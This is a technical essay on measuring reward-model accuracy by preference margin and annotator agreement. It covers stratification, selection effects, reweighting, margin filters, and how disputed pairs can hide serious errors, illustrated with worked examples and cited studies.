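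Annotator agreement needs more votes and has a selection problem. Suppose every pair in a test has a label reliability of 0.80 and the model has an 85% chance of taking the majority side on each. The model matches a single annotator's label on 71% of pairs. On the pairs where two annotators agree, it matches their shared label 81% of the time because requiring agreement removes many of the mistaken labels, even though those pairs are no clearer than the rest.

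*Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), which tests how well text-only language models can lay out images, is an example of how easily this could mislead. Its main automated judge matched single annotators 74.8% of the time, and matched 61 of 74 labels (82.4%) when two annotators agreed and the judge also separated the images. The paper describes such a rise as expected once ambiguous pairs are removed. But this 7.6-point rise is smaller than the 10 points that selection alone produces in the example above, so it isn't evidence that the agreed pairs were clearer.

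The remedy is to keep the votes that define the stratum separate from the vote that scores the model. With four votes per pair, three can define the stratum while the fourth serves as the label, and the evaluator can repeat this with each vote as the label in turn. In the example, the model would then score 71%, the correct figure, whether or not the other annotators agreed. Khorasani and colleagues show the extreme form of the problem in HelpSteer3. When they compared the combined labels with the votes that had produced them, agreement was 100% at every strength from "slightly better" up. They did not count this as an independent check.

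Score gaps from other reward models can serve as a rough substitute for margins or repeated votes when nobody has collected them. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, each time with the pairs in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score under each model, then averaged the ten gaps. In one pair with an average gap of almost exactly zero, the user had requested an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other asked what kind of program the user wanted.

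To check the measure, GPT-4 labeled the validation pairs, which were sorted by average gap into groups of 500. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the group with the highest gaps, 54.4% of a group near zero and 16.4% of the group with the lowest gaps. The gaps in the lowest group are strongly negative, so its pairs are not near-ties. The ten models preferred the response annotators had rejected, and GPT-4 usually agreed with the models.

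That complicates using an ensemble to define strata. If the evaluator sorts pairs by the signed gap, any model that resembles the ensemble will score near 100% in the highest group and near zero in the lowest, so these scores are weak evidence of the model's quality. Sorting by the size of the gap, regardless of direction, avoids this but groups probable labelling mistakes with the clearest pairs. If the highest and lowest groups were combined, GPT-4 would agree with 56% of the labels, hardly more than it does for pairs with a gap near zero. Pairs on which the ensemble strongly disagrees with the label should therefore form a separate group for people to relabel. The ensemble should also exclude relatives of the tested model, since models trained on the same data tend to share mistakes. GPT-4 may have shared some of them too, so its agreement with the ensemble is evidence, but not proof,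 that the original labels were wrong.

The last option is to construct pairs with an intended difference. In the video benchmark by Li and colleagues, PickScore was right on 45.0% of pairs in which the worse video had its segments shuffled, and on 89.6% in one of the groups that used a weaker generator. VideoReward scored 61.0% and 78.2% on the same two groups. People could nearly always see the intended difference, so near-ties don't explain PickScore's 45.0%. PickScore seems largely insensitive to the order of events. Groups like these show what kind of difference a model misses, but they don't form a scale from near-ties to clear preferences.

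A simpler version groups pairs by where the responses came from. *ReFigBench*'s judge agreed with people on 65.1% of decisive annotations when the same model produced both slides using different workflows, and on 75.3% in the remaining comparisons. This grouping needs no extra labels, but two responses from the same model can differ greatly.

For a general test of preferences, the best default is a margin stated by a separate annotator, with repeated votes on a sample to estimate the ceilings. An ensemble is useful mainly for an old dataset with one label per pair, and built-in differences are useful mainly for testing a particular weakness.

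### Why the tested model's own score gap should not define the strata

Sorting pairs by the tested model's score gap can classify a serious failure as a near-tie, although the gap is available for every pair with no extra work. Suppose one of two contract summaries reverses who owes the money. Every annotator calls the correct summary much better, but the reward model scores the correct one 3.0 and the wrong one 3.1. This is an error on a clear pair when pairs are sorted by the annotators' stated margin, but sorting by the model's score gap makes it an error on a close pair, where readers expect errors and tend to excuse them.

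Strata based on the model's own score gap also change whenever the scores change. *ReFigBench* reports its judge's agreement with people by the gap between the judge's two scores, for a single run and for the average of three runs.

| Judge's score gap | Annotations, one run | Agreement, one run | Annotations, three runs | Agreement, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 306 | 46.7% | 395 | 53.2% |
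| 2 to under 5 | 610 | 58.2% | 624 | 60.7% |
| 5 to under 10 | 816 | 70.2% | 842 | 75.7% |
| 10 or more | 1,258 | 87.0% | 1,090 | 90.9% |
| All | 2,990 | 72.4% | 2,951 | 75.1% |

The human choices are the same in both halves of the table, except for 39 annotations that dropped out because the averaged scores were equal. Averaging improved overall agreement by 2.7 points, but it also changed which pairs were in each group. It shrank some gaps that had been wide by chance, so the widest group lost 168 annotations, and the ones that remained were easier for the judge. Combining the new agreement rates with the group sizes from the first run would therefore overstate the overall improvement, giving 4.3 points.

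The units of the score gap are also arbitrary. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 rate part of Anthropic's data on a four-level scale like Meta's. The ratings were well spread, but the score gaps of the paper's reward models clustered around zero. Qin and colleagues interpreted this as a lack of confidence. However, multiplying every score by ten would not change how a model ranks the pairs, but it would widen the gaps enough for fixed boundaries to classify most pairs as clear.

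Accuracy by the model's own gap shows how far to trust the model when that gap is wide. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measures accuracy on the quarter, half and three quarters of pairs with the widest gaps. A developer who plans to send uncertain cases to people needs that figure. It should have a separate table, because a confident model doesn't mean that people saw a clear difference.

### Newer results beside the 2023 figures

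Few reward models from 2025 and 2026 appear to have a breakdown as full as *Llama 2*'s. The closest recent example, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), concerns a language model acting as a judge. Five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and the paper compares the judge with the most common label at three levels of agreement among the five. The paper on *VA-Judger* (2026), a reward model for video with sound, compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with people on 200 pairs of clips of similar quality.

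| Test | What defines the groups | Closest group | Clearest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2*, helpfulness model and test | Stated margin | 54.7% | 80.7% |
| *Llama 2*, safety model and test | Stated margin | 55.3% | 94.3% |
| *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, language model judge | Agreement among five people | 75.5% | 93% |
| *VA-Judger*, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Clips of similar quality | 60% | – |
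| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, its own reward model | Stated margin | – | 72.8% |

These figures do not show progress since 2023. The conversation study's 75.5% comes from turns on which only two of the five people chose the same label, but it measures a simpler yes-or-no verdict. The labels must come from a finer scale, because with only two options at least three of five people always agree. People who chose different labels on that scale may still have given the same yes-or-no answer. On the exact labels, the judge scored 34% in the lowest-agreement group and 63% where all five people agreed.

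*VA-Judger* took the 60% as a sign that Gemini was unreliable on close pairs and replaced its choices with human labels. That was reasonable for a model meant to follow human taste. But the 60% has an interval of about 53 to 67%, and readers can't tell how far it is below the ceiling without knowing how often people agree with each other on the same clips.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested only on the 291 pairs that users had called "much better", because repeat judgements of the "slightly better" pairs were so inconsistent. On these pairs, existing Skywork-Reward-V2 models averaged only 58.8%, about what *Llama 2*'s helpfulness model scored on "slightly better" ones. The users were judging answers to their own questions, so a strong preference could reflect a personal taste that a general reward model has little chance of predicting. If users' repeat choices are a guide, the highest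 achievable accuracy is between about 74% and 85%. The new model's 72.8% may therefore be close to the limit, though this range is very rough because it is based on 46 repeated pairs.

Some researchers report correlation rather than accuracy by level of disagreement. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike language models' answers are, removed comparisons from a set of 500 in steps, starting with the least disputed. Removing 25 lowered one reward model's correlation with human scores from 0.246 to 0.200. Part of this drop may occur because removing the comparisons people agree on can also narrow the spread of human scores, which lowers correlation. The subsets also overlap, so the figures don't isolate how the model did on the most disputed comparisons.

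### How large a difference between strata has to be

*Llama 2* also used its strata to test a change in training. Meta's engineers subtracted a margin, m, from the score gap inside the usual loss:

Loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Here σ converts a score gap into a Bradley-Terry probability. With a larger m, the model needs a wider score gap to reach the same loss. The engineers tried a small version, with m ranging from 1 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "unsure", and a large one, ranging from 3 down to 0. They tested all three models on helpfulness pairs.

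| Training | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The paper concludes that margins improve accuracy on more separable pairs, and that the large margin improves it further but reduces it on pairs with similar responses. Compared with no margin, the large margin raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and lowered it by 0.2 on the "unsure" ones, for an average gain of 0.4.

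The paper does not report the size of each group or how often the models disagreed, and both are needed to judge whether these changes exceed sampling error. Only the pairs that exactly one of the two models gets right affect the difference in their accuracy. If those pairs are a share q of the N pairs in a group, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(q/N). Meta held out 1,000 examples from each of 14 weekly batches, so suppose that the helpfulness test had 14,000 pairs, including 2,000 "significantly better" and 4,000 "unsure" ones, and that q was 10% in every group.

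- The average gain would be 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.9.
- The gain on "significantly better" pairs would be 1.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 3.0.
- The change on "unsure" pairs would be −0.2 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 0.8.

On these assumptions, the gain on clear pairs is probably real, the average gain may not be, and the "unsure" pairs show no detectable change. The 0.7-point drop on "unsure" pairs from the small to the large margin would also have an interval that includes zero. If the helpfulness test was half as large, the gain on clear pairs would be doubtful too.

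These intervals also leave out variation between training runs. The same recipe with the data in a different random order produces a slightly different model, and the table gives one result per recipe. To claim an improvement of one percentage point or less in one stratum, a developer needs several training runs as well as a large test set.

The ablation gives another reason not to sort pairs by the model's own scores. *Llama 2* reports that training with margins pushed the scores towards two extremes, more so with the larger margin. If the strata had been defined by fixed score gaps, many pairs would have changed strata between rows of the table, so the rows would not have been comparable.

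### When the mix of pairs changes

Meta collected its preference data while it was improving the chat model that wrote the responses. As the chat model got better, annotators more often compared two good answers. The share of "negligibly better / unsure" pairs rose sharply over the 14 batches, and the share of "significantly better" pairs fell. A reward model can then improve while its average accuracy drops, as in this invented case.

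| Stratum | Pairs in batch 1 | Accuracy in batch 1 | Pairs in batch 2 | Accuracy in batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 500 | 88% | 200 | 91% |
| Moderate | 300 | 70% | 300 | 73% |
| Close | 200 | 54% | 500 | 56% |
| All | 1,000 | 75.8% | 1,000 | 68.1% |

Accuracy rises by 2 or 3 points in every stratum, but the average falls by 7.7 points because half the pairs in batch 2 are close. The drop is about four standard errors, so it would be statistically significant even though it comes entirely from the change in the mix of pairs.

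To correct for this, the evaluator chooses one reference mix and applies it to both batches:

Reweighted accuracy = Σ (share of the stratum in the reference mix × accuracy in the stratum)

Reweighted to batch 1's mix of pairs, batch 2 scores 0.5 × 91% + 0.3 × 73% + 0.2 × 56% = 78.6%, a gain of 2.8 points. Reweighted to batch 2's mix, batch 1 scores 65.6%, and the gain is 2.5 points. Both gains are positive because accuracy rose in every stratum. If accuracy had risen on clear pairs and fallen on close ones, the choice of mix could have decided whether the model appeared to improve, so the evaluator should choose the mix in advance and publish the accuracy for each stratum next to the reweighted figure. The 2.8-point gain has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so 1,000 pairs per batch are too few to be confident of it.

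A fixed test set can underrepresent recent comparisons. Meta's first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and its last 249,356, but each contributed 1,000 test examples. The last batch made up 18% of the data but only about 7% of the test set. To estimate how the reward model will do on the newest chat model's answers, an evaluator should use the latest batch's mix of preference margins as the reference.

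Reporting results by prompt source can reveal a change that the average hides. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's social chatbot. For each version, the developers measured how often a reward model preferred the new version's answers to the old one's. For version 12, the rate was 70.7% on users' prompts and 43.7% on internal ones. A plain average of the two would have been 57%, well within the 50 to 65% typical of successful versions. In a live test with users, one of the two main engagement measures hardly moved and the other fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had overfitted the chatbot to the reward model, and they now treat a wide difference between the two rates as a warning.

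Reweighting assumes that a stratum contains equally difficult pairs in both batches. This assumption probably fails for Meta's data, because the company asked annotators to write simple prompts at first and harder ones later. Annotators may also use the scale differently as responses improve, rating a difference "better" that they would earlier have rated "slightly better". To check for this shift, the evaluator can mix a few hundred unmarked early pairs into each new batch and have the current annotators rate them again. If the ratings of these pairs have changed, the boundaries between strata have shifted too, and comparisons over time should use only the repeated pairs until the evaluator has corrected for the shift.

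## Filtering and weighting test pairs by margin

Reweighting changes how much each margin stratum contributes to a reward model's average accuracy. A margin filter goes further and removes every test pair whose margin or annotator agreement falls below a threshold. Both are forms of margin-weighted accuracy:

Margin-weighted accuracy = Σ (w × correct) / Σ w

Here w is the weight of a pair, usually larger for wider margins, and "correct" is 1 or 0. If every weight is 1, the result is ordinary pairwise accuracy. A filter gives pairs above the threshold a weight of 1 and pairs below it a weight of 0. The result depends on how the margins in a test set are distributed, so weighted accuracies from two datasets are not directly comparable.

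The invented test of 1,000 pairs shows how much the weights matter. The reward model's measured accuracy is 92.3% on the 400 clear pairs, 71.0% on the 300 pairs of medium difficulty and 51.0% on the 300 close ones.

| Weights on clear, middling and close pairs | Margin-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (ordinary accuracy) | 73.5% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 80.3% |
| 1, 1, 0 (300 closest pairs removed) | 83.2% |
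| 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 83.4% |
| 1, 0, 0 (only the clear pairs kept) | 92.3% |

Removing the 300 closest pairs raises the same model's measured accuracy from 73.5% to 83.2%. The accuracy ceiling also rises, from 78.5% to 88.6%, so the model stays about 5 points below it. A reader who saw the two scores on different benchmarks could easily think they came from different models.

### Filters that benchmark builders use

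Many benchmark builders drop pairs on which annotators disagree. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, and had three doctoral students independently judge each pair against a written criterion. They discarded 23% of the instances because the criterion was invalid, then 15% because the students' preferences conflicted, and kept 3,725 pairs. Dropping the conflicting pairs probably does less harm here than it would without the written criterion. People who want different things from an answer can still agree on which answer better meets a stated requirement, so fewer of the conflicts should be matters of taste.

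For the original HelpSteer2 release, Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *HelpSteer2* (2024), filtered ratings of single responses in several steps.

1. At least three annotators rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale.
2. If their ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated it.
3. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most, and the annotation company removed the work of annotators it did not trust.
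4. They dropped a pair if the remaining ratings of either response still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples.

Wang and colleagues excluded about half of all annotations in total. Agreement on helpfulness, on a scale where 0 means chance, rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.706 after improvements to the process and 0.791 after the last filter. They chose the 2-point limit as a compromise because annotators may differ through personal preference as well as misunderstanding. The validation set is 5% of the filtered data, so testing a reward model on it does not measure how the model performs on the disputed pairs.

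A disagreement filter is also an imprecise way to find close pairs. Suppose three people label every pair in the 1,000-pair test and the evaluator keeps only unanimous pairs. On average, the filter removes 57 of the 400 clear pairs and 144 of the 300 middling ones, yet it keeps 77 of the 300 close ones, because three people who are nearly guessing still agree about a quarter of the time. The model scores 87.5% on the remaining pairs, more than it scores when the evaluator removes exactly the 300 closest pairs, because requiring unanimity also removes many mistaken labels. With five annotators, the same rule would remove more pairs of every kind, so a unanimity filter is stricter on benchmarks with more annotators.

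Another common filter removes ties and weak preferences. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models on 891 pairs from an online arena, using only prompts where the human vote had a decisive winner. On the 195 coding pairs, one model scores 73.9% and the other 57.3%, but without results on the tied votes, the filter's effect on either score is unknown. For *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of experts to discuss five edited versions of an image and rank them, placing similar versions in the same tier. The researchers drop pairs within a tier, so a ranking with one image in the top tier, two in the second and two in the third yields eight of the ten possible pairs. Their benchmark has 3,072 pairs. Because the experts had to agree on each ranking, this filter removes pairs that both saw as equal, not pairs on which they held opposite views.

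When human labels are scarce, language models or reward models can vote instead. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, had three language model judges compare corrections of the same sentence and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. Four people then judged 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded ones. They reached a consensus on 62% of the kept pairs and 38% of the discarded ones, so the filter favoured clearer comparisons but still kept 19 pairs without a human consensus and discarded 19 that had one. Among kept pairs with a consensus, people chose the judges' winner 77.4% of the time, so about one label in four was wrong. Requiring unanimity also cannot remove an error that all the judges make, and these judges shared a tendency to favour rewrites less than people did. On pairs where only one of the corrections rewrote the sentence,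 the judges preferred the rewrite 66.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people.

The training data for Skywork-Reward-V2 also suggests that the quality of such a filter depends on the quality of its judges. When Liu and colleagues filtered that data with older reward models, people agreed with the labels of 69% to 72% of the pairs the filter kept. When they combined two stronger reward models, agreement rose to 86%.

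A filter can also keep pairs whose separately assigned scores differ widely. When Luo and colleagues prepared training data for their reward model, they discarded groups of images whose scores hardly varied. Test builders often do the reverse to keep a benchmark difficult. Liu and colleagues excluded pairs with wide margins from DeepResearch RewardBench for this reason. For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score responses from 1 to 5 in half-point steps and used only pairs whose scores differed by less than 2.5 points. People who compared a sample of the helpfulness pairs agreed with the resulting labels 75.4% of the time. A reward model's score of 75% on a test like this may be a better result than 85% on a test that keeps only clear winners.

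### Why filtering can help

The strongest statistical reason to filter is that noisy labels make real differences between models harder to detect. By the earlier noise formula, the measured difference in accuracy is the true difference multiplied by 2c − 1, where c is label reliability. Suppose one model agrees with the majority preference 10 percentage points more often than another, and the two choose differently on 20% of pairs. The table gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level.

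| Label reliability (c) | Measured difference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10 points | 150 |
| 0.95 | 9 points | 190 |
| 0.80 | 6 points | 430 |
| 0.55 | 1 point | 15,700 |

At c = 0.55, the evaluator needs roughly 100 times as many pairs as with noiseless labels, because the required number grows with the square of the shrinkage. Mixing close pairs with clear ones also does some harm, since each close pair adds as much random variation to the total as a clear pair but almost no information.

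In the 1,000-pair test the harm is moderate. Suppose one model is better than another by the same amount in all three groups, and the two models disagree equally often in each. Removing the closest 300 pairs then improves the comparison about as much as collecting 28% more pairs with the original mix. Weighting each pair by 2c − 1 (0.9, 0.6 or 0.1 in the earlier table) is slightly better, equivalent to about 34% more pairs. Weighting keeps the small amount of information in close pairs and needs no threshold, but the evaluator has to estimate c for each group.

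A separate argument for filtering is based on how much harm errors do. If the margin measures how much worse the inferior response is for the user, the expected loss on a pair is the probability of an error times the margin. For a reward model that errs as often as a single annotator would, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that probability.

| Quality gap | Probability of an error | Expected loss |
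|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45.0% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.14 |

The model errs almost ten times as often at a gap of 0.2 as at a gap of 3, but the expected loss is smaller at 0.2. The expected loss is largest at a gap of about 1.3, so even on this argument pairs with middling gaps deserve the most attention, rather than the clearest pairs. Ordinary accuracy counts these errors equally. If w is the quality gap, one minus the margin-weighted accuracy is the share of the total quality at stake that the model loses through wrong choices, which is often closer to what a developer wants to know.

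*Llama 2* makes a related claim, that accuracy on more distinct responses matters most for improving the chat model. It cites its table of accuracy by stated margin and the observation that annotators agree more often on distinct pairs. Those results show that a reward model's accuracy is higher, and easier to measure, on distinct pairs, but not that it matters more there. Testing that would require two reward models, one better on clear pairs and the other on close ones, training a chat model with each, and having people compare the results. The paper's test of margins in the training loss compared the accuracy of the reward models, not the quality of chat models trained with them. The claim is plausible for a weak chat model, which often produces one good answer and one bad one, but becomes less plausible as the chat model improves. Meta's annotators reported more and more close pairs over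 time.

### When a near-tie is worth counting

The expected-loss argument requires a margin that measures utility, which pairwise choices may not provide. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether comparisons support a meaningful numerical reward or only an ordering of the responses. It therefore measures a reward model's error by how often the model and the true reward disagree about which response in a pair wins. A reversal counts as a full error and a tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half, regardless of the margin.

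Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 95–5 vote split implies a wider gap than a 55–45 split, but this gap measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If two essays differ only by a typo, almost everyone would choose the one without it, though almost nobody would lose much by getting the other one. A filter based on agreement would keep that pair as a clear case. If a filter is meant to reflect how much people lose by getting the worse response, annotators have to say how much better the winner is.

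The argument also fails for near-ties that come from opposing preferences. If half of users strongly want a short answer and half strongly want a long one, the average gap is zero, so the formula gives either choice an expected loss of zero. Yet whichever answer the model picks, half the users get the one they dislike. Dropping the pair hides that one fixed ranking cannot serve both groups.

Small errors can also add up during training. Suppose a reward model slightly favours longer answers, and reinforcement learning lengthens a chat model's answers in ten steps. Each step lowers the quality by 0.2, so people would prefer the earlier version in only 55% of comparisons, and a margin filter would probably drop all ten pairs. After ten steps the quality has fallen by 2, and people would prefer the original answer in 88% of comparisons. An evaluator could miss the fault unless the test also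 compared the original answer with the final one.

A filter can favour the model that agrees with the majority less often. In this invented comparison, a rival model scores 2 points lower than the original on the clear and middling groups of the 1,000-pair test and much higher on the close group.

| | Original model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the majority side, clear pairs | 97% | 95% |
| Takes the majority side, middling pairs | 85% | 83% |
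| Takes the majority side, close pairs | 60% | 90% |
| Takes the majority side, all pairs | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Measured accuracy, all pairs | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| Measured accuracy, closest 300 removed | 83.2% | 81.6% |

The two models have the same ordinary accuracy because noisy labels conceal most of the rival's advantage. Filtering out the close pairs puts the original model ahead. That ranking suits a developer who needs to reject plainly bad answers, but not one who chooses among good answers and wants the majority's favourite. Filtering treats close pairs as unimportant, which readers can't tell from the score alone. This is most dangerous when an answer in a close pair contains a serious mistake that is easy to miss.

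### Filtering on the tested model's own score gap

Some evaluations keep only the pairs on which the tested reward model gives the two responses very different scores. This measures accuracy at partial coverage, which is how often the model is right when its uncertain predictions are excluded. The test set can therefore differ between models, whereas a filter based on human votes removes the same pairs for every model.

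*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models trained on users' reactions in ordinary chatbot conversations, such as complaints or signs of satisfaction. The models score each response between 1 and 4. On the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench, a public test for reward models, the two versions of WildReward scored 77.0% and 78.4% over all pairs. Keeping only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, about half of the total, raised accuracy to 87%. Accuracy on the other half must therefore have been between 67% and 70%, still well above chance.

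The 87% is useful to a developer who plans to send the uncertain half to people or to a stronger model, as Peng and colleagues suggest, but it is a poor basis for ranking models. A model that scores 85% on both halves is more accurate overall than one that scores 87% on the half with its widest margins and 70% on the rest, but a table of filtered accuracies would rank it second. The same threshold also removes a different share of pairs for each model, because score scales are arbitrary. In the video benchmark by Li and colleagues, dropping only exact ties was enough to change the rank of most models. An evaluator comparing filtered accuracies should keep the same share of pairs for each model, such as the half with the widest margins, and report full accuracy alongside.

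*RewardUQ* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping all pairs in the denominator. Its reward models give each response a range of plausible scores, and a prediction counts as confident if the two responses' ranges do not overlap. Each pair is then classed as confident and right, confident and wrong, unsure and right, or unsure and wrong. If a gap above 0.2 counted as confident, WildReward would be confident and right on about 43.5% of all pairs and confident and wrong on about 6.5%. A model that skipped all but its ten easiest pairs could reach 100% accuracy on those ten, but its confident-and-right rate would be close to zero.

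### Do filters change which model wins?

Few studies score the same reward models with and without a margin filter, but Zhou and colleagues did something close to it. They asked two language models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B, to compare the responses in each pair ten times, and took the share of the 20 votes that went to the more popular response as the confidence, c. A reward model that matches the label then earns c, and one that contradicts it earns 1 − c. The credit for a pair can also take the form

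(1 − c) + (2c − 1) × correct

The 1 − c term is the same for every reward model, so this score ranks models exactly as margin-weighted accuracy does when w = 2c − 1. The weight rises from 0 for a pair with a 10–10 split to 1 for a unanimous pair. The researchers rescored 16 models on their helpfulness pairs, and the table lists the top seven.

| Model | Unweighted accuracy | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
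| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% (1st) | 87.5% (1st) |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 81.8% (2nd) | 84.6% (6th) |
| Mistral-Large | 81.7% (3rd) | 85.8% (joint 3rd) |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% (4th) | 86.0% (2nd) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.1% (5th) | 85.8% (joint 3rd) |
| Qwen2-72B | 81.0% (6th) | 85.7% (5th) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 78.7% (7th) | 80.9% (10th) |

Weighting raised every model's score, by 1.8 to 4.7 points, and mostly preserved their order. Of the 120 pairings of the 16 models, 110 kept their order, eight reversed and two became ties. The reversals happened between models whose scores were already close. Only 0.8 points separated second place from sixth before the weighting, so Eurus-RM-7b's fall of four places is a smaller change than it seems.

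Some of the changes may come from the choice of voters. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B, whose votes set the weights, gained 4.7 points each, more than any other model. The conventional reward models gained 2.9 points on average, and the language models used as judges gained 4.0. A model tends to make its mistakes on pairs where its votes are split, and this scheme gives those pairs less weight. Human votes would have been a fairer source of weights. The voters' confidence was also only a rough guide to human agreement, which was 66% on pairs with a confidence below 0.7 and 79% on those above 0.9. People therefore agreed well above chance on pairs that the scheme gave little weight.

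The weighted scores were no better than the unweighted scores at predicting how well the reward models would pick answers in best-of-n selection. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the weighting made the test easier. The result does not support the idea that discounting uncertain pairs makes a benchmark more useful. It comes from only one experiment, with weights from two language models, but it is the most direct evidence here on that question.

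Studies that change labels instead of removing pairs also find that rankings move less than individual results. Jha replaced one group of annotators with another on MultiPref, which reversed 29.8% of the items but left a ranking of six language models unchanged. The ranking was stable largely because there were so few models. Jha estimates that an equal disturbance would change a ranking of ten models with a probability of 0.86. In image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared model rankings before and after corrections to the labels of a difficult benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.90, so about 95% of model pairs kept their order, assuming no ties. Both studies rank systems by many small results that partly cancel, and neither tested reward models, so they are only a guide to what a margin filter would do.

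The second study also shows that a model's accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many of its individual results change. On one set of images, corrected labels turned 26% of a model's errors into successes and 13% of its successes into errors, but its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. A developer who had used the old labels to find the model's weaknesses would have studied many images the model got right and overlooked many it got wrong.

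If bad labels are the main worry, an evaluator can look for them directly. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to flag suspect items from the pattern of models' answers. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspect items, the figure was 95%. A margin filter, by contrast, removes sound labels on close pairs along with the bad ones, and it keeps a wrong label if the annotator was confident. The audit also found that some reward models agreed with wrong labels unusually often, and those models would keep an undeserved advantage on any mislabelled pairs that pass a margin filter. Because the flags come from models' answers, however, a correctly labelled pair could be flagged if most models get it wrong for the same reason, so people should check flagged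 pairs before deleting them.

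## Finding serious failures among low-margin pairs

A margin measures how clearly people preferred one response to another, not what would happen to someone who acted on the worse one. A serious difference can produce a small margin if few annotators notice it, if those who notice it disagree about it, or if a shared preference for another feature of the worse response outweighs it.

Suppose two answers about a child's medicine are equally well written, but one gives ten times the safe dose. A share p of annotators notice the error and choose the safe answer, and the rest choose at random. The safe answer then receives this share of the votes:

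p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

If one annotator in ten notices that an answer recommends an overdose and the rest split evenly, the safe answer gets 55% of the votes. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same 55% for two sound answers with a quality gap of 0.2, so a vote count cannot distinguish an overdose from slightly worse phrasing, though a pharmacist could in a minute.

The majority vote can be worse than chance if the annotators who miss the error have a reason to prefer the dangerous answer. If 10% of annotators notice the error and 60% of the rest prefer the dangerous answer because it is longer, the safe answer gets only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46% of the votes, and the majority label is probably wrong. A reward model with the same bias toward length will match that label, and the test will count its error as a success. Corrections for label noise don't help, because they assume that the model's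 errors and the annotators' errors are independent.

Annotators can also split evenly because they hold opposing views, such as when half want a chatbot to refuse a risky request and half want it to answer. The average margin is then zero, even though all of them think the choice is important.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, and they also examined what the disputes were about. They used individual votes from both datasets, whose makers had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators judged each pair, and each could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better.

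HelpSteer2 inferred preferences from the separate helpfulness ratings of the two responses, treating a 1-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. It also restored the pairs that the public release had left out because of high disagreement, bringing the total to about 12,000.

The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes for the disagreements. Three of the researchers independently classified 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages in this table do not add up to 100%.

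| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two refusals that differ in approach | 20% | 0% |

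Most of these causes are matters of taste or interpretation, so Zhang and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to treat the minority's votes as noise. But the rows on errors and refusals matter most to someone looking for serious failures. Multiplying the error figures by the share of pairs in dispute suggests that between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset involve a disputed error. This is only a rough indication of how much an audit might find, because the samples were small and many of the errors were probably minor.

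The researchers suggest two reasons why annotators disagree about responses with errors. An error can be hard to detect, or annotators may all see it but disagree about how much it matters. More careful checking resolves the first kind of disagreement but may not resolve the second.

### Reward models stay decisive on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues measured score gaps on HelpSteer2 and found that a reward model can be nearly as decisive about disputed pairs as about clear ones. On MultiPref, reward models were also decisive about ties. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a large public reward model, implied an average probability for its preferred response of 84% where annotators agreed on a winner and 76% where most called a tie. A smaller Bradley-Terry model that the researchers trained on majority labels gave 79% and 66%. Training on every individual vote lowered these figures to 67%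 and 58%, so the model became less confident about clear pairs as well as ties.

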